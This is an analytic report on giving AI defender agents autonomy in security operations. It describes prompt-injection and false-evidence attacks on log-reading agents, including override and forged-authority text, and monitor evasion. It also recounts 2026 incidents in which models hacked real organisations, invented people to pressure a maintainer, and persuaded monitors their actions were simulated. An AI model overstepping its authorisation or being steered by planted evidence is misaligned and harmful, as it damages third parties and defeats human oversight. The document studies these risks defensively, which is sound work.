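In its alert, CISA asks organizations to designate "authorized users" who can perform containment actions the organization has already approved and tested. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) presents this as a call for speed, and advance approval should save time. But the alert doesn't mention AI agents that act alone. A SOC could comply by giving a human analyst on the night shift a short list of permitted actions.

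In an article from one of the most enthusiastic vendors, Aubley argues for much more autonomy, with AI finding and removing attackers at machine speed "without waiting for human approval at every step". But people would still have to approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems such as the production database, and the rules would differ for workstations, production servers and critical infrastructure.

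SecurityWeek's *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* warns companies not to confuse automation with safety. Antipov would let an agent investigate on its own within authority that people have granted in advance, but put tighter limits on its power to block systems or remove employees' access.

These positions mostly concern different actions, so they conflict less than they appear to. Aubley and the Australian Signals Directorate would both let the agent act alone on the laptop, and the May guidance might too if the company can show that the action is low-risk. None of these sources argues for isolating the database without a person's approval.

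The main disagreement is about access. Aubley's agent works across accounts, machines and cloud services, so it needs broad privileges even if people approve its most important actions. The May guidance would deny it those privileges whether or not it asked an analyst first. The advice is least clear about privileged accounts like the backup account.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

A company can settle such cases one action at a time. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table with one row for each kind of work in which an agent's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records how much autonomy the agent has, who answers for its actions, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible, and when the company will reconsider. But in a 2026 survey that Zeltser cites, 39% of organizations said they used generative AI for security informally, with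 no policy.

The matrix has five levels of autonomy, which Zeltser adapted from those for self-driving cars. For isolating a laptop, they would work like this:

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Manual | An analyst does everything without AI |
| L1 | Advisory | The agent recommends isolation and an analyst carries it out |
| L2 | Supervised | The agent isolates the laptop after an analyst approves |
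| L3 | Conditional | The agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions |
| L4 | Independent | The agent acts alone and a person reviews its actions later |

Zeltser explains in a summary for the training company SANS that the biggest step is from L2 to L3, because L3 is the first level at which the agent can act without someone approving each action.

The company sets a level for each of five classes of action: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. A change is a Write if the agent can undo it itself, in the same system and with the authority it already has, and a Delete if it can't. Isolating a laptop is a Write because the agent can reconnect it. Killing a process is a Delete because the data it held in memory is permanently lost. Quarantining a file is also a Delete because restoring it depends on a saved copy that may have expired.

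The company sets the level based on the action's class, how much damage a mistake could do, and whether someone could reverse the mistake before the damage spreads. Isolating a laptop and isolating the production database are both Writes, but the company would lose orders before anyone could reconnect the database.

In Zeltser's sample row for isolation, the agent starts at L2, where an analyst approves each isolation and an incident response lead must also approve isolating any server or more than five workstations. After three months of accurate isolations, the agent can move up to L3. It may then isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval, but only on high-confidence detections. Two false isolations in three months move it back to L2.

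This standard is much stricter than the cost calculation. An agent that isolated a laptop after every alert in the example would make two mistakes in about half an hour. The row's limits address problems that the calculation leaves out, such as 100 angry people calling the help desk. But the standard may be too strict. If an agent stopped ten real intrusions and isolated two laptops by mistake, sending it back to L2 would probably do more harm than good. A company could instead set a maximum rate of false isolations and compare it with the number of attacks the agent stopped.

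Permission above L2 also expires, and the agent drops back to L2 if the person responsible does not renew it. A significant change to the agent's model should prompt a new review, because its record comes from the old model. Expiry could cause trouble if it fell on a holiday weekend and nobody was there to approve isolations.

Because of the risk of prompt injection, Zeltser advises keeping an agent's costly or hard-to-reverse actions at L2 or below, or setting tighter limits on them, when the agent reads untrusted content. A defender agent constantly reads attackers' data, so this advice applies to nearly everything it does. The limit of five workstations helps because an attacker who tricked the agent could not make it isolate the whole company in one incident. But the matrix is only a record, so the company still needs technical controls to enforce it.

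The matrix can conflict with least privilege when the agent disables an account. Disabling counts as a Write if the agent can also enable accounts, but as a Delete, which seems to warrant less autonomy, if it cannot. Yet an agent that can enable accounts is more dangerous if its credential is stolen, because the thief could use it to turn the attacker's account back on.

The company doesn't have to give the agent that power. Zeltser allows a Delete at a high level when a mistake wouldn't destroy anything worth keeping. The backup account should only ever log on from the backup server, so a logon from a sales laptop is much stronger evidence than an ordinary alert. The company could let the agent disable the account on that condition alone, without calling anyone for approval. If it turned out to be a mistake, an analyst could re-enable the account and run the missed backup the next day.

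## Misuse of the access by attackers and by the agent itself

If the agent can disable the backup account without approval, anyone who controls the agent, or knows what triggers it, can stop the company's backups. An attacker might steal the agent's credentials, plant text in the logs and emails it reads, or fake an intrusion so that the agent disconnects healthy machines. The agent might also exceed its authority with no attacker involved.

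### Stealing the agent's credentials

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners warn that attackers can steal an agent's keys or tokens when an organization never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them poorly. A thief who uses the credentials directly bypasses limits built into the agent's software, such as approval steps.

The theft may also be hard to notice. The console records the thief's commands under the agent's name, and detection tools flag unusual behavior. A defender agent normally searches every log and disables accounts at night, so a thief doing the same through the agent's account would stand out less than one doing it through a salesperson's.

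In 2026, a security company's scanner exposed the company's credentials during its ordinary work. The model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package during a hacking test on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package in about an hour. One was the scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point Claude had set up, and Claude used them to get into more of the company's systems. The scanner was not an AI agent, but a defender agent that opens suspicious files would face the same danger if it could reach valuable credentials while doing so.

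### The confused deputy

An attacker who can trick the agent into acting for them doesn't need its credentials. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone manipulates a more privileged program into doing what they could not do directly.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the term "confused deputy" for a procurement agent that an attacker manipulates into changing contracts and approving payments. The term also fits their example of an update agent that deleted firewall logs at the request of a malicious insider. The machine correctly checked the agent's permissions, but nobody checked whether the insider was allowed to delete the logs. Better protection for the agent's password would not have helped, because the agent used the password itself.

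The problem is harder for a defender agent. The company could have checked the insider's request against the insider's own permissions, but an intruder who writes text into a log makes no such request and is not supposed to be giving the agent instructions at all.

### Text planted in the evidence

A defender has to read text that attackers write, because that text is often the evidence. Attackers choose the web addresses they request, the domain names their programs look up and the usernames they type when trying to log on. Someone with no account at the example company could type a sentence into the username box, and that sentence could end up in the logs the agent searches.

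Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that putting text in a request is easier for an attacker than planting it in a web page or document, which someone then has to retrieve. The defender's own systems store the text from the request and pass it to the model. A single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

The test used GPT-4o-mini and artificial logs. Each attack log contained one of four kinds of added text: an open command to ignore earlier instructions, a forged note from someone in authority, an imitation of the log's own formatting followed by a harmless verdict, or a command made to look like encoded data. The model then had to classify the event, summarize it or recommend a response. Each combination of text, task and defense included 120 attacks.

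Forged notes made the model classify an attack as harmless 68% of the time when it had no protection, while open commands never did. Imitated formatting did the most damage to summaries, spoiling 96% of them. In those summaries, the model rarely called the attack harmless outright, but it left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. An analyst reading such a summary would have had little reason to open the log.

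Pandey and Bhujang tried three defenses. One labeled every field as untrusted data. Another used the same labels and removed suspicious phrases, and the last combined the labels with a fixed set of permitted answers. The average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defense to 11.8% with fixed answers. But this average includes two kinds of text that hardly ever worked, and a real attacker would use the ones that did. The picture is worse if one looks only at the most successful text in each case:

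| Defense | Classifying | Summarizing | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Labels | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labels and phrase removal | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Labels and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

A model that can only answer "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious" can still pick the wrong one. By this measure, fixed answers were no better overall than removing phrases, and for classification they were worse than labels alone.

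Current models may be much harder to fool than GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o-mini could not act on a network in these tests. But an attacker can gain a lot just by getting the agent to dismiss an alert.

### False faults and harmful repairs

Some companies use AI agents to repair faults in running software, a practice called AIOps. When an alert arrives, these agents search logs and measurements and choose a fix, much as a defender agent would. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, showed that an outsider with no privileged access to the system could mislead such agents.

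The attacker sent each application a stream of faulty requests. The application logged the resulting errors along with text from the requests. This text contained a plausible explanation for the errors and a repair that would weaken the system, such as returning to a version with a known flaw. The errors also set off the alert that started the agent.

Pasquini and colleagues tried this on three demonstration applications, with two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. They ran each combination five times, for 180 trials. The agent chose the attacker's repair in about 90% of them. Another language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and a manual check of 20 trials found no mistakes.

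They also replaced the false diagnosis with ten ordinary prompt injections, most of which told the agent to drop its instructions or play a role. None worked, and the agent recognized more than half of the attempts as malicious. Together with the failure of open commands in Pandey and Bhujang's test, this suggests that the models had learned to reject commands in their data but not false evidence. Accepting false evidence is the more serious weakness for a defender agent, because it has to draw conclusions from evidence that attackers helped to produce.

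GPT-4.1, the stronger model, was harder to fool, but it still chose the harmful repair in 82% of trials in the more careful of the two agent designs. Both models are well behind current ones, so the rate today could be much lower.

Human approval might not have stopped these repairs. The agents often added accurate details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server, which made it more convincing. An analyst who checked those details would have found them correct.

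Prompt injection detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed all the false diagnoses, and a research detector called DataSentinel missed 85%. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter specifically for these attacks, and it stopped all of them. The filter identifies in advance which parts of each log entry an outsider can fill in, and replaces them with neutral labels before the agent reads the entry. The agent completed 17 of 36 ordinary test runs with the filter and 18 without it.

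*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) draws the broader lesson that system logs and measurements are a channel an adversary can write to. Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on AI agents in a SOC as well, although they did not test any. That seems likely, but their filter may not transfer as easily. An agent repairing a fault can usually do without the text a user typed, but a SOC often needs it because the strange web address an intruder requested may be the only sign of the attack.

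### Staged intrusions

Nothing was wrong with the three applications before the faulty requests arrived. The alert went off when an application returned more than 100 errors within a minute, which an outsider could easily cause. An attacker could also trick a defender agent with a false alarm, faking signs of an intrusion on a healthy machine so that the agent isolates it.

In the example network, an attacker who plans to encrypt the company's files would want to stop the backups first. The agent disables the backup account when that account logs on from a sales laptop, so an attacker who has cracked the password could stop the backups by logging on from one. The rule is still sensible, because someone with that password can do much worse than stop a backup. But it should respond only to successful logons. If failed attempts counted, anyone on the network could stop the backups without knowing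 the password.

Staged alarms also undermine the calculation of whether isolating a machine is worth the disruption, because it assumes that false alarms are accidental. An attacker can choose which machine to target and when, and may be able to fake the evidence that a second check would examine. If the agent is allowed to isolate only five workstations per incident, the attacker could use up that limit on healthy laptops, perhaps the analysts' own, before starting the real attack elsewhere.

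Evidence on how well this would work is limited. Pasquini and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which attackers manipulated trained network defenders by tampering with the signals the defenders received. In both, the attacker already had a foothold inside the network, as the attacker on the sales laptop does.

An attacker who wants to provoke a particular response has to predict how the agent will behave, and practice may help. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against defenders in the CAGE 4 and Cyberwheel simulators. One language model summarized the logs of earlier attacks. A second, with 7 billion parameters, proposed a strategy, and a third turned it into a program that ran against the defender. The second model then learned from the result.

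On average, the four CAGE 4 defenders lost about seven times as many points as they did against the standard attacker, and the least affected lost a little over twice as many. In Cyberwheel, the defender's score fell from 4,575 to 36, partly because the attacker learned to give up on machines that behaved like decoys.

Rice and colleagues increased the losses of KEEP and H-MARL about sixfold without training the attacker. They changed its settings by hand so that it gained full control of machines faster and spent more of its time disrupting services, which CAGE 4 penalizes heavily. These numbers therefore do not necessarily mean that the attacker had learned to outwit the defenders. Neither experiment tested faked alerts, but both are a reason to be careful about giving an agent more autonomy after three months of accurate isolations, since the attackers in those months may not have adapted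 to it.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. After OpenAI disclosed the breakout, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests, and by September it had identified four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

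- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach it.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published the package on PyPI. Early on, it reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company was real.
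- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It revised this view in September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the evidence that it was not in a simulation became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model usually continued its attack in the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly.

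A search that began with about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity. But when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

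Most of the actions were part of a single agent's sustained attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Another agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

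The task was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it assumed that models with safety training would not need the instruction.

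### What carries over to a defender agent

All of these agents had orders to attack something, and they ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. A defender agent would have orders to protect a network it is authorized to work on. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. The 80% and 30% figures therefore don't estimate how often a defender agent would overstep.

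Clear limits also seem to help. Opus 4.7 continued its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorization. A company can tell its defender agent exactly which machines it may isolate, whereas the instructions in Anthropic's tests set no such limits.

But an agent can overstep even when its task is not offensive. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes to the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change.

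A defender agent could exceed its authority in a similar way. Suppose the company lets it isolate laptops but not touch the domain controllers. The agent sees an intruder on a controller and finds an administrator's password in the logs, where someone once typed it into a command. Using the password might stop the intrusion. Anthropic had seen an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, search for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs. The agent might also reason, as Opus 4.7 did, that it is allowed to act on any system it can reach.

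Asking the agent to explain itself would not be a reliable safeguard. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. A defender agent that had wrongly decided a server was compromised could give an equally convincing explanation.

Overreach by a defender might also be harder to notice than what happened in these tests. AISI discovered its incident because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A defender agent could use the credentials the company had given it to isolate a server it was supposed to leave alone. It would not need to break in or hide its traffic, and the console would record the isolation as an ordinary containment action.

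## What follows when one console controls every machine

The management console that records the agent's actions can also send one command to all 1,000 machines in the example company. The defense needs that power because an analyst who had to log on to each machine to block the attacker's address, at five minutes per machine, would need more than 80 hours. One request from the console blocks the address everywhere within minutes.

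A command sent by mistake, or by someone with stolen access to the console, can reach as many machines as a legitimate one. If the defender wrongly isolated every machine, the whole company would stop working. Moving everything to one console may make mistakes rarer, since the company has fewer systems to configure and watch, but the worst mistake would do much more damage.

The CrowdStrike outage, the SolarWinds compromise and the Stryker attack each did its damage through a product that customers had trusted with broad access, though no AI defender caused any of them.

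### CrowdStrike, July 2024: a faulty update

CrowdStrike's endpoint sensor, Falcon, has a driver in the Windows kernel, and the company regularly sends it new detection rules so it can recognize new attacks. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent two rules, one of which crashed Windows. The company withdrew the faulty update 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), but by then millions of machines had received it.

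The underlying fault had been in the sensor for nearly five months. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the sequence:

1. In February, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule, for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition listed 21 values for a rule to examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. CrowdStrike's tests and its first four rules of this type accepted anything as the 21st value, so the sensor never looked for it.
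3. One of the July rules required a particular 21st value. CrowdStrike's checking software approved the rule because it, too, assumed that the sensor would supply 21.
4. The sensor tried to read the missing value and read memory beyond the end of the list. Because this happened in the kernel, all of Windows crashed.

Customers could do little to protect themselves. Cautious companies ran a sensor one or two versions old to avoid faulty releases, but they had no such choice about detection rules, which CrowdStrike sent to every sensor version that supported them. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to roll out rules gradually and let customers control when and where they arrive.

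Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The harm was far out of proportion to that share because so many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned hospitals' internet services from outside and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as fetal monitoring and access to medical images. Such scans cannot prove that CrowdStrike caused each disruption, but on one of the study's two measures, outages rose to 128 that day from an average of six a day over the previous two weeks.

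Withdrawing the rule did not repair the machines that had crashed. Someone had to go to each one, as Tully and colleagues note, because a machine that crashes whenever it starts can't receive instructions from a console. Most of the hospital services were back within six hours, though about 8% were out for more than two days. CrowdStrike reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by July 29, ten days after the update.

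The vendor caused the damage through its own access, which let it change how every customer's sensors behaved without asking. The vendor of a defender agent would probably have similar access to the agent's model and instructions. A bad change to those might be harder to notice than a crash. For example, a new model might mistake a common payroll program for malware and isolate every machine that runs it. Each isolation would look like a response to a real attack, so the vendor might take days to see the pattern.

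Restoring the old model would not reconnect those machines, but a command from the console normally could. Repair could therefore be much faster than it was for CrowdStrike's customers. The harm from a mass error depends a lot on which actions the agent may take, because a company can recover from 1,000 mistaken isolations in a day but would need longer after 1,000 mistaken wipes.

### SolarWinds, 2020: a trusted product that let the attacker in

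CrowdStrike damaged its customers' machines by accident. In the SolarWinds compromise, attackers used a vendor's updates on purpose.

SolarWinds sold Orion, a product for monitoring servers and network equipment. Orion had to connect to much of a customer's network, and it often stored administrator credentials for the equipment it monitored. Attackers broke into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion and added a backdoor. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds signed the altered updates and published them as usual, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

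SolarWinds told investors that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers' server, and the attackers then chose which networks to enter. The White House later said they had exploited nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. In some networks, the attackers stole the key that signs logon tokens, which let them forge logons to cloud accounts. The operation stayed secret until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a theft from its own network. CISA then ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion, so they lost a monitoring tool just as they had to search their networks for an intruder.

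Orion was mainly a monitoring tool, but it gave attackers an excellent way in because it held credentials and customers installed its updates without suspicion. Letting a defender agent read data but not act reduces the risk from the agent's own mistakes. It does much less to stop an attacker who can change the agent's software, particularly if that software runs with high privileges on the machines it monitors.

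The attackers exploited well under 1% of the networks that had installed the backdoor. They presumably wanted to stay hidden, but each intrusion also required skilled people. With a defender agent in Orion's place, they might have needed fewer people. The agent would already have information about each network and access to its logs, and the attackers could have told it to search thousands of networks at once for valuable accounts. They could also have told it to dismiss any alert about their own activity. The victim would be less likely to notice this than an agent that had stopped working.

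### Stryker, March 2026: a stolen administrator account

Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, managed its laptops and phones through Microsoft Intune, a cloud console with a command for remotely erasing a device, such as a lost phone. On March 11, 2026, attackers used that command on tens of thousands of devices, without needing to alter anyone's software.

A source told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had taken over an administrator account and created a new Global Administrator account. BleepingComputer's report, republished by Fixed Intel as *Stryker attack wiped tens of thousands of devices, no malware needed*, says nearly 80,000 devices were wiped between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC, or 1:00 and 4:00 a.m. at Stryker's headquarters in Michigan. That is an average of more than seven devices a second. Intune carried out commands from an account that had permission to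 give them. Analysts found no sign that the attackers had broken into Intune itself, according to McCann (2026), in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*.

The security company SOCRadar points out that Stryker has not publicly confirmed all of this. Stryker at first reported no sign of malware in its *Customer Updates* (2026), but on March 23 it added that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread to other machines.

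A group called Handala, which the US Justice Department ties to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility. Its figure for the damage is far higher than anyone else's:

| Number | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200,000 | Handala | "Systems, servers and mobile devices" |
| Nearly 80,000 | BleepingComputer's anonymous source | Devices wiped through Intune |
| 40,000 | Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo | Laptops only |

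The two lower numbers are consistent with each other. Becker's Hospital Review's *Stryker takes temporary financial hit from cyberattack* reports that Lobo mentioned other computers and employees' phones in addition to the laptops, and these could easily bring the total to 80,000.

Part of the remaining gap may be servers, which companies usually manage with tools other than Intune. Employees' posts quoted in Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* describe many wiped servers. But servers are unlikely to account for another 120,000 machines. Stryker has about 56,000 employees, so Handala's number would mean more than three machines per employee. The group also claimed to have shut offices in 79 countries, while Stryker's website lists 61, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The best estimate is therefore about 80,000 devices wiped through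 Intune and an unknown number of servers, although the 80,000 comes from a single anonymous source.

Three hours of commands stopped Stryker's production for almost three weeks, Lobo told investors (*Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Some hospitals had to postpone operations because implants did not arrive. Employees who had enrolled their own phones lost personal data. Stryker was still working through the backlog of orders when it reported its second-quarter results, according to MedTech Dive.

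Stryker reports that products running on separate systems in Amazon's and Google's clouds kept working. The attackers had very wide access, but only within the company's Microsoft environment.

A defender agent has little need for the wipe command, since rebuilding machines can wait until an attack is over. Withholding it would greatly limit the harm from a stolen or mistaken agent. It would not help if the agent could also create administrators, because a thief could create one with permission to wipe, as Stryker's attackers apparently did. Attackers might also use planted evidence to trick an agent that decides for itself into wiping machines, which Stryker's attackers needed an administrator's account to do.

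On the other hand, a good defender agent might have saved most of Stryker's devices. A new Global Administrator erasing laptops at one in the morning is an unusually clear sign of attack. At their average rate, the attackers would have wiped about 900 devices if the agent had taken two minutes to notice and respond, and more than 13,000 if it had waited half an hour for someone to wake up and approve the response.

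But to stop them, the agent would have needed to read Intune's records and disable a Global Administrator. That authority belongs in Tier 0, and the allied agencies advise against giving an AI agent anything like it. Someone who took over such an agent could lock out every real administrator and then wipe the devices. A week after the attack, CISA (2026) recommended requiring a second administrator's approval for wipes and other high-impact actions. This would have blocked the same commands without giving anyone new authority, provided the attackers could not create or steal a second account.

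### When thousands of companies share one defender

The example company's console controls 1,000 machines. The console vendor's systems may send updates to millions, so the vendor has much the same control over its customers' machines as the console has over the company's laptops.

A vendor's share of all machines is a poor measure of this concentration. CrowdStrike's update affected less than 1% of Windows machines, yet about a third of the hospitals that Tully and colleagues could measure had disruptions that day. All the hospitals they measured used the same brand of medical records software, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. A regulator would still learn more about dependence on one vendor by counting the hospitals, airports and banks that use it than by counting machines.

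AI may concentrate risk in ways that customers can't see. A hospital could buy defender agents from two vendors so that each can back up the other. But if both vendors build on the same language model, both agents may make the same mistake. Even different designs can fail together, as when the five approaches to sorting alerts all missed the same 26 attacks.

In April 2010, a faulty update caused McAfee's antivirus product to misidentify svchost.exe, a core part of Windows, as a virus and quarantine it. Computers running a common version of Windows XP lost their network connections or kept restarting. This is a closer example of what a defender agent might do wrong than CrowdStrike's crash, because the McAfee software ran as designed but misclassified a file that nearly every customer had.

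Attackers can also cause shared mistakes. An attacker could buy a copy of a widely sold agent, test false evidence on it until some fools it, and then use that evidence against every company that has the agent. If companies used 1,000 different agents, the attacker would have to repeat much of that work for each one.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a defender agent with a 1% chance per year of making a mistake that shuts the company down. If the agents fail independently, about ten companies shut down in an average year, and nearly always between two and 20. If all 1,000 companies share an agent that fails everywhere at once, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 shutdowns happen in one year out of 100, with none in the other 99. If outside specialists can repair 50 companies a week, they can deal with ten shutdowns within a week but need 20 weeks for 1,000.

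Real agents would fall between these extremes, because each company's network and data are different. The shared agent may also be more reliable. If its chance of failure is 0.1% instead of 1%, the average drops from ten shutdowns a year to one, and each company is right to prefer it. But many companies could still fail together, and the harm would fall largely on other people, such as patients whose nearest three hospitals all use the same agent. A company choosing a vendor has little reason to consider that harm.

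### The case for concentration

A large vendor sees attacks on many customers, so it can use what it learns from the first victim to protect the rest. In the SolarWinds attack, most of the thousands of organizations with the backdoor had no realistic chance of finding it themselves. After FireEye published its findings, other security companies could add the backdoor to their detection rules within days. On December 16, three days after the announcement, Microsoft's antivirus software began quarantining the altered Orion files on customers' servers. Leaving each customer to find and remove the files would have taken much longer.

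Vendors can also correct their own mistakes quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes, and machines that came online later were safe. If 1,000 companies had each written a bad rule, some would have taken far longer to find the cause. Small organizations gain the most from this, because few of them can pay analysts to work nights. If a water utility gets an alert at two in the morning, the practical alternative to a large vendor's agent may be no defense until staff arrive.

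These arguments are strong for sharing data and expertise but weaker for sharing authority. A vendor can tell all its customers about a malicious file and leave each customer's own system to decide whether to remove it. This takes longer, and some customers will not act in time, so the vendor's direct control may be worth the risk during a fast-spreading attack. For most actions on domain controllers and other critical servers, a company could reasonably use the vendor's information but decide for itself what to do.

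### Who can direct the defender

A company that buys a defender agent may assume that it controls the agent, but several others can influence what the agent does.

The vendor can change the software, sometimes without the customer's consent. When Microsoft quarantined the Orion files, it protected customers but also took a product out of service on servers it did not own. In a more worrying case in September 2024, the Russian security company Kaspersky, which was leaving the American market, replaced its antivirus product on many American customers' computers with another company's, UltraAV. Some customers were surprised to find a program they had never chosen running with the high privileges that antivirus software needs. If the agent depends on another company's language model, that company can also change the agent's behavior by updating the model, perhaps unintentionally.

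Governments can direct some customers. CISA could order federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion, but it could only urge private companies to protect Intune after the Stryker attack. A government can also act through the vendor. Kaspersky was leaving the US because the Commerce Department had banned its products in June 2024. It said the Russian government could direct the company, whose software had administrator privileges on customers' machines. The department did not need to show that Russia had already misused that access. Kaspersky denied being a threat.

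Democratic governments have some powers of this kind too. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets agencies require technology companies to help with investigations, but it forbids agencies to make them build in a systemic weakness. A company whose agent comes from a vendor in one country and runs on a model from another could be exposed to legal demands on both the vendor and the model's developer.

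With ordinary software, an outside expert can sometimes find a secret change by comparing the new version with the old. A secret change to a defender agent could be one sentence, added to the instructions the vendor keeps on its own servers, that tells the agent to ignore a certain kind of logon. The customer would see only that the agent had examined an alert and closed it with a plausible reason.

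## Protecting the defender from attackers while keeping it possible to stop

A company must be able to switch off its defender agent if it suspects that someone has secretly changed the agent or sees it isolating the wrong machines. An intruder with a stolen administrator account would also want to switch the agent off and may use the same commands, so any protection that stops the intruder can also hinder the company.

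### How security software resists being switched off

Intruders often try to disable security software before they steal or encrypt anything. On the sales laptop, an attacker with administrator rights could try to stop the endpoint sensor, change its settings or uninstall it. Tamper protection makes this harder, mainly by denying local administrators powers they would normally have.

To stop the sensor, the attacker's program has to request access to it from the Windows kernel. An administrator can get this access to nearly any ordinary program. But if the sensor runs as a protected process, the kernel blocks other programs from ending it or writing to its memory unless they have at least the same level of protection. To run its sensor this way, a vendor needs a Microsoft-signed driver that loads early in startup.

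Tamper protection also covers the sensor's settings. When it is on, even an administrator cannot turn off Microsoft Defender's virus scanning from the laptop itself, only from the management console. Many products also require a removal token to uninstall the sensor. This is a password that the console issues, often a different one for each machine. CrowdStrike calls its version a maintenance token.

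Determined attackers can still get around these measures. In 2023, the security company Sophos described AuKill, a tool that installs an outdated driver from a Microsoft utility and uses the driver's kernel access to shut down protected security software. Other intruders restart the machine in Windows' safe mode, where many security products don't run. Attackers can also leave the sensor running and block its connection to the console. The SOC would then see only that the sensor had stopped reporting, as it does whenever someone closes a laptop.

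### Who has final control

Tamper protection moves final control of the sensor from the laptop's administrator to the console's administrator. A technician at the sales laptop may be unable to remove a faulty sensor until someone with console access issues a token. If the console runs in the vendor's cloud, the company also depends on the vendor to keep the console working.

When the usual route failed during the CrowdStrike outage, technicians had to start machines in safe mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Many machines had encrypted disks, so the technicians also needed recovery keys, and some companies had stored those keys on servers that had crashed too. A company should therefore keep some recovery keys and removal tokens offline and lock them away, because an intruder could also use them.

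The defender agent should not be able to turn off tamper protection or issue removal tokens. It can isolate a laptop without either power. With them, an attacker who stole its credentials could uninstall every sensor in the company. Tamper protection on the laptops does not protect the agent itself, which usually runs on a server or in the vendor's cloud. An attacker who wants to stop the agent would target that system or the console.

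### NATO's design for an agent that has to survive alone

This problem is harder for military systems, because their owner may be unable to reach them at all. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Kott, Pihelgas and Panico, 2018) gives the example of isolated vehicles, which human operators can't easily reach and can't defend fast enough. A NATO research project that began in 2016 designed the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) for such systems. A later overview, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), describes AICA as an agent that takes action as well as monitoring.

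In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018) assume that malware has, or may have, infected at least one computer on a single vehicle, ship or drone. A distant security operations center can't take over if the enemy is jamming the radio or the crew is keeping radio silence to avoid detection. The crew, if there is one, probably has neither the skill nor the time to fight malware.

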